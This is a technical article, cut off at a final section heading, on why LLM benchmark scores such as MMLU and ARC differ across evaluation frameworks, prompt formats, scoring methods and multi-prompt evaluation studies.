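The claim about the harness and templates was already wrong when Sadjoli and colleagues published it. A narrower claim, that the harness had no ready-made formats a user could apply to a task by name, would have been correct until the preview of version 0.5.

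As Sadjoli and colleagues describe HELM, the claim holds even for individual scenarios, though saving a new template requires writing a Python function.

LLMeBench's paper and README describe no feature that rewords an instruction, changes labels such as "Review:" or runs the same items under several generated templates. The README lists tutorials on updating an asset, using advanced commands and adding new components, but none on automatic rewording. Yet Sadjoli and colleagues write that LLMeBench, like the evaluation library Unitxt, can create prompt variations automatically from its built-in task templates. Someone who wants to know how much a score depends on wording might choose LLMeBench because of this claim.

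LLMeBench selects few-shot examples automatically, which may be the source of the confusion. With MMR, the prompts for two test items contain different examples. But each item gets only one prompt, so a researcher can't tell from the results whether the model would have answered it differently under another prompt. To find out, the researcher has to write a second asset with different wording and run both. A 2024 poster by Dalvi and colleagues likewise lists "Try a model with different prompts" among the things users can do.

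The claim about Hugging Face models is out of date and was probably inaccurate from the start. EleutherAI built the harness to compare its models with GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an API. The July 2024 rewrite of the harness's API code also implies that earlier API code existed.

An LLMeBench asset specifies the model together with the prompt, so the wording can differ from one model to the next. Sadjoli and colleagues, however, also include LLMeBench among the frameworks that use one static prompt for all models. Users can work that way, and the poster suggests running the same prompt on several models to compare them. In LAraBench, the wording may have differed between models. Abdelali and colleagues note that their paper prints only some of the prompts for "the different models and settings" and refer readers to LLMeBench for the complete list.

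## One benchmark, several implementations: MMLU and ARC

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard ran the LM Evaluation Harness, whereas Meta had adapted the original code from MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley. To find the cause, the company behind the leaderboard tested eight models with both programs and with HELM, and published the results in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

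### Three programs and one set of questions

All three programs put five solved examples before the test question. Without those, and with an invented question, the prompts looked like this:

```
[Original code]
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy.
Which organ pumps blood through the body?
A. Liver
B. Heart
C. Spleen
D. Pancreas
Answer:

[HELM]
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy.
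Question: Which organ pumps blood through the body?
A. Liver
B. Heart
C. Spleen
D. Pancreas
Answer:

[Harness]
Question: Which organ pumps blood through the body?
Choices:
A. Liver
B. Heart
C. Spleen
D. Pancreas
Answer:
```

HELM's prompt also had an extra space in the first line. The programs differed more in how they decided what the model had answered:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest.
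- HELM had the model generate its most probable next token, which had to be the correct letter.
- The harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of four whole answers, such as "B. Heart".

The third method can select an answer other than the one with the most probable letter. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.40 and C a probability of 0.35. After "B", it gives "Heart" a probability of 0.6, and after "C", it gives "Spleen" 0.8. The whole answers have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.28, so the harness selects "Spleen" while the original code selects "Heart".

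These are the scores in percent. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones are far better.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | **63.6** | **63.7** | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | **52.7** |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
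| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points. With the harness, LLaMA-65B loses 15 points and Falcon-40B takes first place. Falcon-7B, which is last with the original code, moves up to fifth, ahead of LLaMA-7B. (The post's ranking chart is less reliable than its table. A reader in *MMLU blog post discussion* (2023) noticed that the chart has LLaMA-30B in the wrong place for the original code.)

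The harness also halves the gap between the best and worst models, from 38 points to 19. The top score falls, and the three weakest models rise from about 25%, the level of random guessing, to 33–35%.

The reason the LLaMA models lost so much is less clear. Once a good model has produced the letter, it can copy the rest of the answer from the prompt, so the text after the letter should rarely change the result. One possible explanation is that the harness didn't score the letter at all. Biderman and colleagues give a configuration for the old method in which the scored text is just "Heart". If a model gives most of the probability to letters, all four words get low probabilities, and comparing them is a poor test of its knowledge. That version of the harness also had a tokenization problem that disadvantaged LLaMA models, which would help explain why Falcon-40B lost only three points.

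Hugging Face considered choosing the method with the highest average score, to show as much of the models' ability as possible, and thought this would favor the original code. In Hugging Face's table, however, HELM has a slightly higher average (42.6% against 42.3%). A high average is also a weak reason to prefer a method. The original code compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. This rules out every other reply, which may help weak models too much, and many commercial APIs don't return the probabilities.

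Volunteers rewrote the harness's MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. Harness MMLU scores from early 2023 therefore come from a different test than later scores.

### Developers' scores against HELM's in 2024

Developers of commercial models usually ran MMLU with private code, so a framework that matched the original code could still produce different scores. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, reran 25 models with the same five examples per subject and compared the results with the developers' figures. Nine models scored within a point of those figures, but Claude 2.1 scored 5.0 points lower in HELM and GPT-4 scored 4.0 points lower.

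These gaps were large enough to affect comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Instant and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B both had a reported score of 73.4%, but in HELM, Claude Instant scored 68.8% and Qwen1.5 32B scored 74.4%.

Gu and colleagues reproduce these results and write in the caption that self-reporting overestimates MMLU scores. The developers' reported scores were higher than HELM's for all eight closed models in the comparison, but lower for 13 of the 17 open models. The developers of closed models may have used prompts that raised their models' scores. HELM's format, which required a single letter as the reply, may also have suited those models badly.

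Claude 3 tended to answer in full sentences, so Mai and Liang added an instruction to reply with only a letter. Claude 2's API rejected the standard prompt because it lacked Anthropic's conversation format, so they changed the prompt for that model too. Both changes seem reasonable, but they mean that even this comparison did not use exactly the same prompt for every model.

Some developers deliberately compared scores obtained with different prompting methods. Google announced an MMLU score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, using an elaborate method that had the model reason at length, and compared it with the 86.4% reported for GPT-4 with five ordinary examples. With five ordinary examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

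The HELM Lite leaderboard uses five of MMLU's 57 subjects, while the HELM MMLU leaderboard uses all of them. The two often have different scores for the same model, so an MMLU score from HELM needs to be labeled with the leaderboard as well as the framework.

### ARC with and without the options

ARC has the additional problem that it has no original prompt to go back to, because it came out before people tested models with prompts. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the benchmark. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B were almost level on Hugging Face's leaderboard, at 59.4% and 60.2%, but 11 points apart in Meta's documentation for Llama 3, at 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 solved examples and could call the result "25-shot ARC-Challenge", but the leaderboard used the cloze format and Meta used the lettered one.

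Biderman and colleagues tested the effect by running five models from 2022 and 2023 in one version of the harness, with no solved examples. For ARC-Challenge, they compared cloze prompts with lettered ones. For MMLU, they kept the same lettered prompt and changed only whether the harness scored the letter or the option's text (the hybrid format). The scores are in percent, with 95% margins of error.

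| Model | ARC, cloze | ARC, lettered | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 ± 2.8 | 26.6 ± 2.5 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 24.5 ± 0.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 ± 2.8 | 25.9 ± 2.5 | 29.1 ± 0.8 | 25.4 ± 0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5 ± 2.8 | 42.8 ± 2.8 | 39.8 ± 0.8 | 41.3 ± 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 ± 2.9 | 72.4 ± 2.6 | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 58.6 ± 0.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 ± 2.8 | 81.3 ± 2.2 | 59.7 ± 0.8 | 67.1 ± 0.7 |

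On ARC, the lettered format lowers GPT-NeoX-20B's score by 11 points and raises Mixtral-8x7B's by almost 25, so Mixtral's lead grows from 19 points to 55. In the MMLU columns, where the prompt is identical, the change in scoring alone raises Mistral-7B's result by 10 points.

Biderman and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt affects how models rank. Their table is weak evidence for this when all five models get the same prompt, because the top three are in the same order in every column and the only two models that change places are at chance level in the lettered format. Comparing scores across columns is much riskier. The smaller model, Mistral-7B, scores 16 points higher in the lettered format than Mixtral does in the cloze format, although Mixtral scores higher when both models are tested in the same format.

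The larger comparison by Gu and colleagues, which gave models five examples, does show a clear reversal when models are compared using the same prompt. On ARC-Easy, the other part of the benchmark, Falcon-7B scored 80.6% and StableLM2-1.6B scored 75.3% with cloze prompts. With lettered prompts, StableLM2-1.6B led by 69.6% to 25.3%.

### Could the format have discredited a dataset?

EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, its own large text dataset. Biderman and colleagues think they might have dismissed the Pile if lettered prompts had been the convention, because the model scored at chance on those prompts. When they inspected its replies, they found signs that the low scores came from a failure to follow the format.

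Scores from Gu and colleagues make such a mistake somewhat plausible. Pythia-6.7B, another model trained on the Pile, scored 72.6% on ARC-Easy with cloze prompts but 24.9% with lettered ones, so a lettered test would have hidden nearly everything it had learned about the subject.

But Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and the first OLMo-7B, whose developers trained them on other datasets, also scored only 25–28% with lettered prompts. Researchers who saw all these results would have had little reason to blame the Pile in particular, and could equally have concluded that the questions were too hard for models of that size.

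The danger seems greater when researchers compare an old dataset with a new one. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo-7B-0424 as an improved version of OLMo-7B, with better training data among the changes. On ARC-Easy, the lettered score rose from 27.0% to 83.6%, and the cloze score from 78.9% to 81.5%. The cloze scores suggest that the new version mostly learned how to answer lettered questions, a useful improvement that someone with only the lettered scores would mistake for a much greater knowledge of science.

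The result also depends on how far into training researchers run the test. OLMo-7B-0424's lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until the model had processed about 400 billion tokens, and then overtook its cloze score. A lettered test at 300 billion tokens would have made the same training data look useless.

### Averaging over questions or subjects

An MMLU score also depends on whether the evaluator averages over the 14,042 questions or the 57 subjects. If subject $k$ has $n_k$ questions and the model gets a share $a_k$ of them right, the difference is

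$$S_{\text{questions}}-S_{\text{subjects}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_k,a_k)}{\bar n}$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of questions per subject, about 246, and Cov is the covariance across subjects. The two averages are therefore equal unless the model does better or worse in large subjects than in small ones. Professional law alone has more than 1,500 questions, about 11% of the total, but counts for less than 2% of the average over subjects.

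The measurements by Gu and colleagues suggest a smaller effect than the several percentage points Biderman and colleagues mention. Across 15 models, the largest difference was 1.6 points with lettered prompts and 0.5 with cloze prompts. With lettered prompts, the average over subjects was higher than the average over questions for 14 models and equal for the other, so those 14 did somewhat worse in the larger subjects.

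A difference of this size can still matter in a close comparison. Llama 2 13B led OLMo-7B-0424 by 1.4 points in the average over subjects and by 2.7 points in the average over questions.

OLMES, Gu and colleagues' proposed standard, uses the average over subjects because it better represents the range of fields. Biderman and colleagues consider the average over questions correct because the official script uses it. Both choices are defensible, but readers need to know which average a score uses.

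It can be hard to find out how a published score was computed. In *MMLU reproducibility issue* (ykoreeda, 2023), a user reports that averaging the harness's subject scores did not reproduce the score on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The leaderboard team replied that it processed the harness's output with its own code.

Meta is more open about this. The Llama 3.1 results on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page have the label "macro_avg/acc_char", where "macro" means an average over subjects. "Char" is less clear and could refer to the letter of the answer or to normalization by characters. Meta produced the scores with an internal library, so outsiders can't read the code to find out which.

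### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Results still differ between frameworks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares scores from its own code with HELM's on 14 benchmarks taken from HELM. On ten, the average rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. On the other four, where models often failed to follow the answer format, it was 0.25. Scores on those four typically differed by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

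Only three models appear in both sets of results, so the correlations are very rough. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two adjacent models lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The 0.25 difference in scores is probably more informative.

For AI agents, the differences can be larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, when run in a standardized setup and 55.4% when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. On a related test, changing only the setup shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15.

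Here, "harness" instead means the software that gives the agent its tools, manages its memory and determines when it stops. A better harness lets the model do more, so part of the gap is a real difference in what the combined system can do. On MMLU, by contrast, the three programs of 2023 differed only in how they presented and scored the same questions.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Where several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

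### Publishing the code and the version

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to publish the exact code they ran. In 2023, Hugging Face linked to the code it had used for all three programs, but it gave a commit hash, which identifies an exact version of the code, only for HELM and the harness. Biderman and colleagues consider publishing the prompts necessary but not sufficient. The MMLU case supports this, because someone with only the three prompts would not have known that one program was scoring whole answers.

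They also want evaluators to publish the models' outputs, report how much they worked on the prompts, and avoid copying scores from other papers unless they can verify that the code was the same. Some companies will find it difficult to publish their evaluation code because it depends on internal systems. Published code is also of limited use when nobody outside the company can run the model. Meta couldn't run Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Chinchilla, so it had to copy their scores into its LLaMA paper.

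Naming a task and its version takes less work than publishing code. If both people use the same public framework, they need only add the library version, because the harness, for example, has changed its chat delimiters between versions. These details are little help in relating a score from the harness to one from HELM.

### OLMES and its rule of the better format

OLMES instead specifies the test itself, so that any framework could run it. For each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, it fixes the layout, the five solved examples and the normalization. For any benchmark with more than 1,500 questions, except MMLU, it also fixes a sample of 1,000.

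The evaluator runs every model in both the lettered and the cloze format and keeps the higher score. On ARC-Challenge, this gives Llama 2 7B its cloze score of 54.2% and Llama 2 13B its lettered score of 67.3%. The gap between the two models is 13.1 points, compared with 2.0 if both get cloze prompts and 14.7 if both get lettered ones.

This rule keeps weak models from scoring at chance because they can't handle letters, and it lets strong models use the format that suits them. But two OLMES scores may come from different formats, in which case the gap between them partly reflects whether a model has learned to answer with letters. Taking the higher of two noisy scores also tends to raise the result a little, mostly for models that do about equally well in both formats.

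Gu and colleagues tested whether small changes to the prompt affected scores. In one variant they changed the punctuation and labels, in another they replaced three of the five examples, and in a third they did both. For five models on three benchmarks, the average score over the original prompt and the three variants was within 1.4 points of the original score. This is reassuring for ordinary prompts, but they expect larger differences with unusual ones.

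OLMES is mainly useful for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. It does not cover written answers, the rules for extracting results from them, or how to divide a prompt into messages for a chat model. It therefore does not apply to most scores that companies now publish for their leading models.

### Documenting the evaluation

Other proposals leave the choice of method open and ask evaluators to describe it. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, about who made an evaluation, what it tests, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. The researchers, all at Meta, answered them for three benchmarks. For one of these, HumanEval, they warn that the prompt's format can change results by 10%.

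A factsheet might not have revealed the problem of 2023. The HumanEval example describes the procedure in three short steps: the model writes a function, the evaluator runs it against tests, and each test counts as a pass or a fail. An equally brief description of MMLU could say that the model receives a question with four options and gets a point for the right one, which would be true of the original code, HELM and the harness. A factsheet helps only if people fill it in with enough detail, including which strings' probabilities the program compares.

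It also describes an evaluation method, so one factsheet can serve many models, but the settings of each run need a separate record. Reuel and colleagues combine benchmark descriptions with data on individual runs and flag results with missing settings. They found that 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic item needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template. When a developer and an outside group both reported a result, the outside group supplied these items 16.6% of the time and the developer never did.

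Much of their data comes from the shared repository of Batzner and colleagues, which converts results from HELM, the harness and other sources into one file format. The repository keeps both of LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores as valid records of different runs. It also accepts incomplete records, because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results, so a correctly formatted record may lack the prompt that produced its score.

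## Scoring a model over many prompts

Publishing a prompt lets other people repeat a test, but the score still depends on that one prompt. Several research groups have therefore proposed running the same questions under many templates and reporting how the scores vary. With $K$ templates, the formula for $S(M)$ gives each model $K$ scores on the same benchmark.

How to summarize these scores depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *State of What Art?* recommends the average for developers presenting a new model, since one lucky or unlucky template has little effect on it. It recommends the maximum for a company that will build one fixed prompt into a product and can search for a good one. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, report the spread, the best score minus the worst. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024),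 in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, prefer quantiles. They treat the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5% quantile as what a user with no prompt-writing experience might get.

### Two models and five templates

Suppose two models answer the same questions under five templates. The scores are invented and in percent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
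| Template 1 | 62 | **78** |
| Template 2 | 64 | **70** |
| Template 3 | **63** | 52 |
| Template 4 | **61** | 41 |
| Template 5 | **65** | 59 |
| Mean | **63** | 60 |
| Best | 65 | **78** |
| Worst | **61** | 41 |
| Spread | 4 | 37 |

Model A has the higher mean and model B has the higher maximum. A company that controls its own prompt should prefer B, while A is safer for an application in which users write their own prompts. An evaluator with a single static prompt would see only one row, so B would look better with template 1 or 2 and worse with any of the other three.

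*State of What Art?* also defines a combined score for choosing a model that has to serve many applications. It multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best score and the mean. Model A gets 0.65 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.637 and model B gets 0.78 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.640. The combined score puts B slightly ahead despite its spread of 37 points, so it cannot replace reporting the mean and the maximum separately.

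Real results can be more extreme. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B each scored 74% with their best template, the highest of 16 models, but they averaged only 17% and 15% over all the templates.

The maximum and the spread also depend on how many templates the evaluator tries. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 prompt formats would increase the spread by at least five points on about 17% of their tasks, so a spread over 12 templates is not comparable with one over 100. The maximum also tends to be too high, because the top-scoring template may have done well partly by luck on those particular questions. Testing that template on new questions corrects for this.

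### Where the templates come from

People can write the templates by hand, as contributors to PromptSource did for BigScience's multi-prompt runs. This takes time, but each template is something a person might use.

Software can also create prompts by recombining their parts. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) did this with an extended version of Unitxt, a library for preparing data and prompts. It used 13 wordings of the instruction, 6 ways of labeling the options (such as letters or Roman numerals), 7 separators between the options, 6 orders of the options, and either no solved examples or five. Together these give 6,552 versions of every question.

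FormatSpread, the tool by Sclar and colleagues, leaves the words alone and changes only separators, spaces, capital letters and the style of numbering. For example:

```
Original:            Passage: [text]
                     Answer:

Without colons:      Passage [text]
                     Answer

In capital letters:  PASSAGE: [text]
                     ANSWER:
```

Rules exclude unnatural layouts, such as a line break after "Passage:" when the fields share a line. Because the words stay the same, the versions almost certainly mean the same thing.

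*State of What Art?* used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write more than 200 paraphrased instructions per task. Human checkers accepted 90% of them for LMENTRY and 84% for BIG-Bench Hard. Removing the rejected ones hardly changed how the models ranked on the average, maximum or combined score, so checking every paraphrase by hand may be unnecessary.

PromptBench, a Python library from Microsoft, tests models on deliberately damaged instructions, such as ones with mistakes a non-native English speaker might make, and compares the results with those for the original instruction. The scores show how far a model's performance can drop, so averaging them with scores from ordinary templates would combine measurements of two different things.

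Some scoring over many prompts can be done within the frameworks. The LM Evaluation Harness can import PromptSource templates, and Brittlebench, a 2026 tool from Meta, wraps the harness and alters the prompts of existing tasks before running them. HELM can switch instructions through its run entries, but its built-in perturbations only change the questions. FormatSpread and PromptBench are separate codebases. Habba and colleagues ran their Unitxt prompts with vLLM. Users can also copy templates from any of these tools into harness task files, with one task per template.

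### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

The best-known results come from models that are now several generations old. Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats per task and either one or five solved examples. The median spread across formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

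In one case, a format with colons after "passage" and "answer" scored 4.3%, and the same format without them scored 82.6%. The task has four categories, so random guessing would score about 25% if they were equally common. This scoring method always picks one of the valid answers, so a score of 4.3% suggests that the colons pushed the model toward a wrong category.

Changing the format could also reverse which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points with one format, the trailing model led by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

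No format suited all models. A format that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A static prompt can therefore unintentionally favor one model.

*State of What Art?* examines wording instead of punctuation, using about 6.5 million responses from 20 models on 39 tasks. Its main measure is Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on those from BIG-Bench Hard. On one BIG-Bench Hard task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

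To test whether the disagreements arose because the models had seen some of the instructions in training, the researchers repeated the analysis with paraphrases that another team had written after the models were trained. They found similar disagreements. Each template ran on at most 100 questions, and on as few as 26 for some LMENTRY tasks, so chance probably explains some of the changes in rank, though it can't easily explain a change of 46 points.

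### Paying for many templates

Using $K$ templates multiplies the number of requests by $K$. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so 100 templates require about 1.4 million requests per model, even with only one request per question for each template.

Habba and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and collected about 250 million responses from small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This took about 5,000 GPU hours, which they value at more than $25,000 at cloud prices. The responses are public, so other researchers can study prompts without running the models again.

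In these data, an OLMo model scores from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, depending on the prompt. That range overstates the effect of wording because one of the six option orders always puts the correct answer first, so a model that always picks the first option would score 100% with that order. Wording alone has a smaller but still large effect. Mistral-7B's accuracy differed by 8 points between instructions, averaged over all the other choices. Adding five solved examples made the scores less variable, but in one comparison they still ranged over more than 20 points on every dataset.

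An evaluator who needs only the mean can use much less computation by assigning each question a random template, as *State of What Art?* does when it tests OpenAI's models. One such run takes as much computation as an ordinary evaluation and estimates the average over all the templates, though it can't show which templates do badly. The researchers repeated it 20 times to make the estimate more stable.

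FormatSpread searches for the highest- and lowest-scoring prompt formats. It first tests many formats on small batches of questions, then uses most of its remaining requests on the formats that look best, and afterwards on those that look worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 requests, it came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the requests equally came within four. For GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats cost under $10 per task on average and found a median spread of 6.4 points.

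PromptEval, the method by Polo and colleagues, estimates the whole distribution. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who answered different questions:

1. Choose a small number of template–question pairs so that every template and every question appears about equally often.
2. Run the language model on these pairs and record each answer as right or wrong.
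3. Estimate a quality $\theta_k$ for each template and a difficulty $\beta_i$ for each question.
4. Predict the missing results and calculate each template's score from the real and predicted results together.

In its simplest form, the predicted probability of a right answer is

$$p_{ki}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_k-\beta_i)}}$$

If a template has quality 1 and a question has difficulty 0, the probability is about 73%. With the same template and a question of difficulty 2, it falls to about 27%. More elaborate versions also use the template's text, so similar templates get similar estimates.

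With 100 MMLU templates, PromptEval estimated the score quantiles accurately using about as much computation as two ordinary runs. The median is easy to estimate, but the best and worst few percent need more data. The formula assumes that a template which helps on one question helps on all of them. A template that helps on arithmetic but hurts on history would violate this assumption.

Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Scores averaged over the 57 subjects varied relatively little across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Most models had an average spread of around 10 points within a single subject. It is therefore much safer to compare models on the overall MMLU score than on the score for one subject, such as anatomy.

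### Measurements on newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the main study of that year, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, asking for the letter of the answer. The two commercial models are now about a year old. For five of the eight models, the table shows the largest drop in accuracy within each type of change, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

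| Model | Question reworded | Extra characters around the prompt | Typos, spacing and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 21.6 | 9.4 |

Rewording did little harm except to GPT-5, which was running with almost no reasoning. However, GPT-4o reworded the questions, not the instructions, so most of these results concern input perturbation rather than prompt variation. The extra characters, such as quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt, come closest to a new template. They badly hurt the smallest Llama model but hardly affected the commercial models.

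A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores. The correlation between the old and new rankings is more informative. Without solved examples, it was 0.63–0.67 for the quotation marks and line breaks, and 0.87–0.91 for milder changes such as spaces around punctuation.

Romanou and colleagues also attribute about half of the variance in most open models' results, and over a quarter in the commercial models', to changes in the prompt. A model's score can be very stable even when the prompt accounts for a large share of the variance. For example, if a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right in half of the prompt versions, its average accuracy is 99%, yet the prompt accounts for about half of the variance because the model never consistently fails a question.

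Other recent results suggest that strong models can be quite stable across prompts. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares prompts on 1,037 questions from practice versions of the US law school admission test. The prompts included an expert persona and a restricted answer format. For both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scores under different prompts were equivalent to within two points in every comparison. But the leading models scored 97–99%, which leaves little room for a prompt to make a difference.

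Developers can also train models to be less sensitive to phrasing. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), the scores of early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models varied by up to 15 points depending on how the same questions were phrased. NVIDIA then trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a mixture of 75% varied and 25% standard instructions, and the variation fell by roughly half on GPQA, MMLU-Pro, competition mathematics and a coding test.

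### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from how evaluators score answers. A new template can change how a model phrases its answer, and a rigid scoring rule may then mark a correct answer wrong. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the answers once with the usual automatic methods and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply.

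On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90% and the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and may be a misprint for 0.017.)

Their templates help explain the difference. One includes an instruction to reply "I have chosen option" and then the choice. Log-likelihood scoring penalizes a model for following this instruction, because it compares the answer options directly after the prompt, where the model would write "I".

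MATH, a set of competition problems, provides further support. Its automatic scoring recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and the rankings were almost as consistent as with the judge. Good extraction rules can apparently replace a judge model. Two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, also became much more stable with the judge, so the effect isn't limited to recent models.

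The evidence is weaker for harder questions. This table shows the average correlation between the rankings from different templates for the same four open models under both methods. The last column comes from human raters, who checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood | Judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
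| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On GPQA, the rankings agree only moderately even with the judge. Hua and colleagues' main GPQA figure is 0.90, but it includes three commercial models, and adding models that differ more in ability can make a ranking look more stable.

The human ratings are also only partly reassuring. On 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, Gemma-2's answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. This variation came from the model's answers, not the scoring. The average can stay steady if a new template corrects about as many answers as it spoils. GPQA is very hard for a model of this size, so many of its answers may be guesses that a small change in the prompt can flip.

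This could explain part of the earlier evidence, because Sclar and colleagues used both log-likelihood scoring and matching of the reply's first words, the kinds of method Hua and colleagues criticize. Spreads were larger with matching, with medians of 12 to 28 points depending on the model. For the Falcon models, accuracy almost exactly tracked the share of replies that contained any valid answer, so most of their sensitivity came from failing to answer in the expected form. A judge would recover some of those points, but not when the model had written no answer at all.

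Some of the results in *State of What Art?* also look like failures of form. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% when asked which of two words rhymes with a third, although guessing would score 50%. Replacing a comma with a colon raised the score to 85%. With the comma, the question could be read as a list of three words. The model may have been able to recognize rhymes but misunderstood the question, or given replies that didn't match the expected ones.

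The differences in DOVE are harder to attribute to the scoring method. Habba and colleagues matched each reply to the option closest in meaning, instead of using log-likelihoods or exact matching, and still found differences of 8 points between instructions. Their models were small, though, and this matching method can also make mistakes.

Judges' decisions also depend on their prompts. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 different judging prompts for AlpacaEval, where the judge rates open-ended answers. The ranking of four similar models changed with 36% of the prompts. Checking a reply against a known answer is easier. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed no model's average by more than one point.

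Hua and colleagues make a good case that the average scores of instruction-tuned models depend less on wording than earlier studies suggested, provided that the scoring is tolerant. Published scores are still no more comparable, because many multiple-choice tasks in the harness use log-likelihoods by default, and a scoring error changes a leaderboard just as much as a model error. Base models often need log-likelihood scoring because their free replies are hard to judge.

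### Who chooses the templates

An average over many templates still depends on which ones the evaluator includes. In the invented example, model A leads 63 to 60. Without template 4, which an evaluator might reasonably reject as badly worded, model B leads 64.75 to 63.5.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) tests six embedding models on 11 tasks, with about 40 prompts per task. By choosing the prompts, the researchers could put any of the six models in first place, including models that came last with the default prompts. A developer who optimized only its own model's prompt could still move that model up several places.

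Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the set of templates. A collection of paraphrases from one language model may contain a hundred versions of the same sentence and none of the short, careless requests that people type. Attacks on the prompt have the opposite bias. For the average to represent ordinary use, the templates need to resemble it, and no standard collection of such templates exists. If evaluators choose the templates before seeing any scores and publish the result for each one, readers can at least recalculate the average without the templates they reject.

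## Giving each model its own optimized prompt

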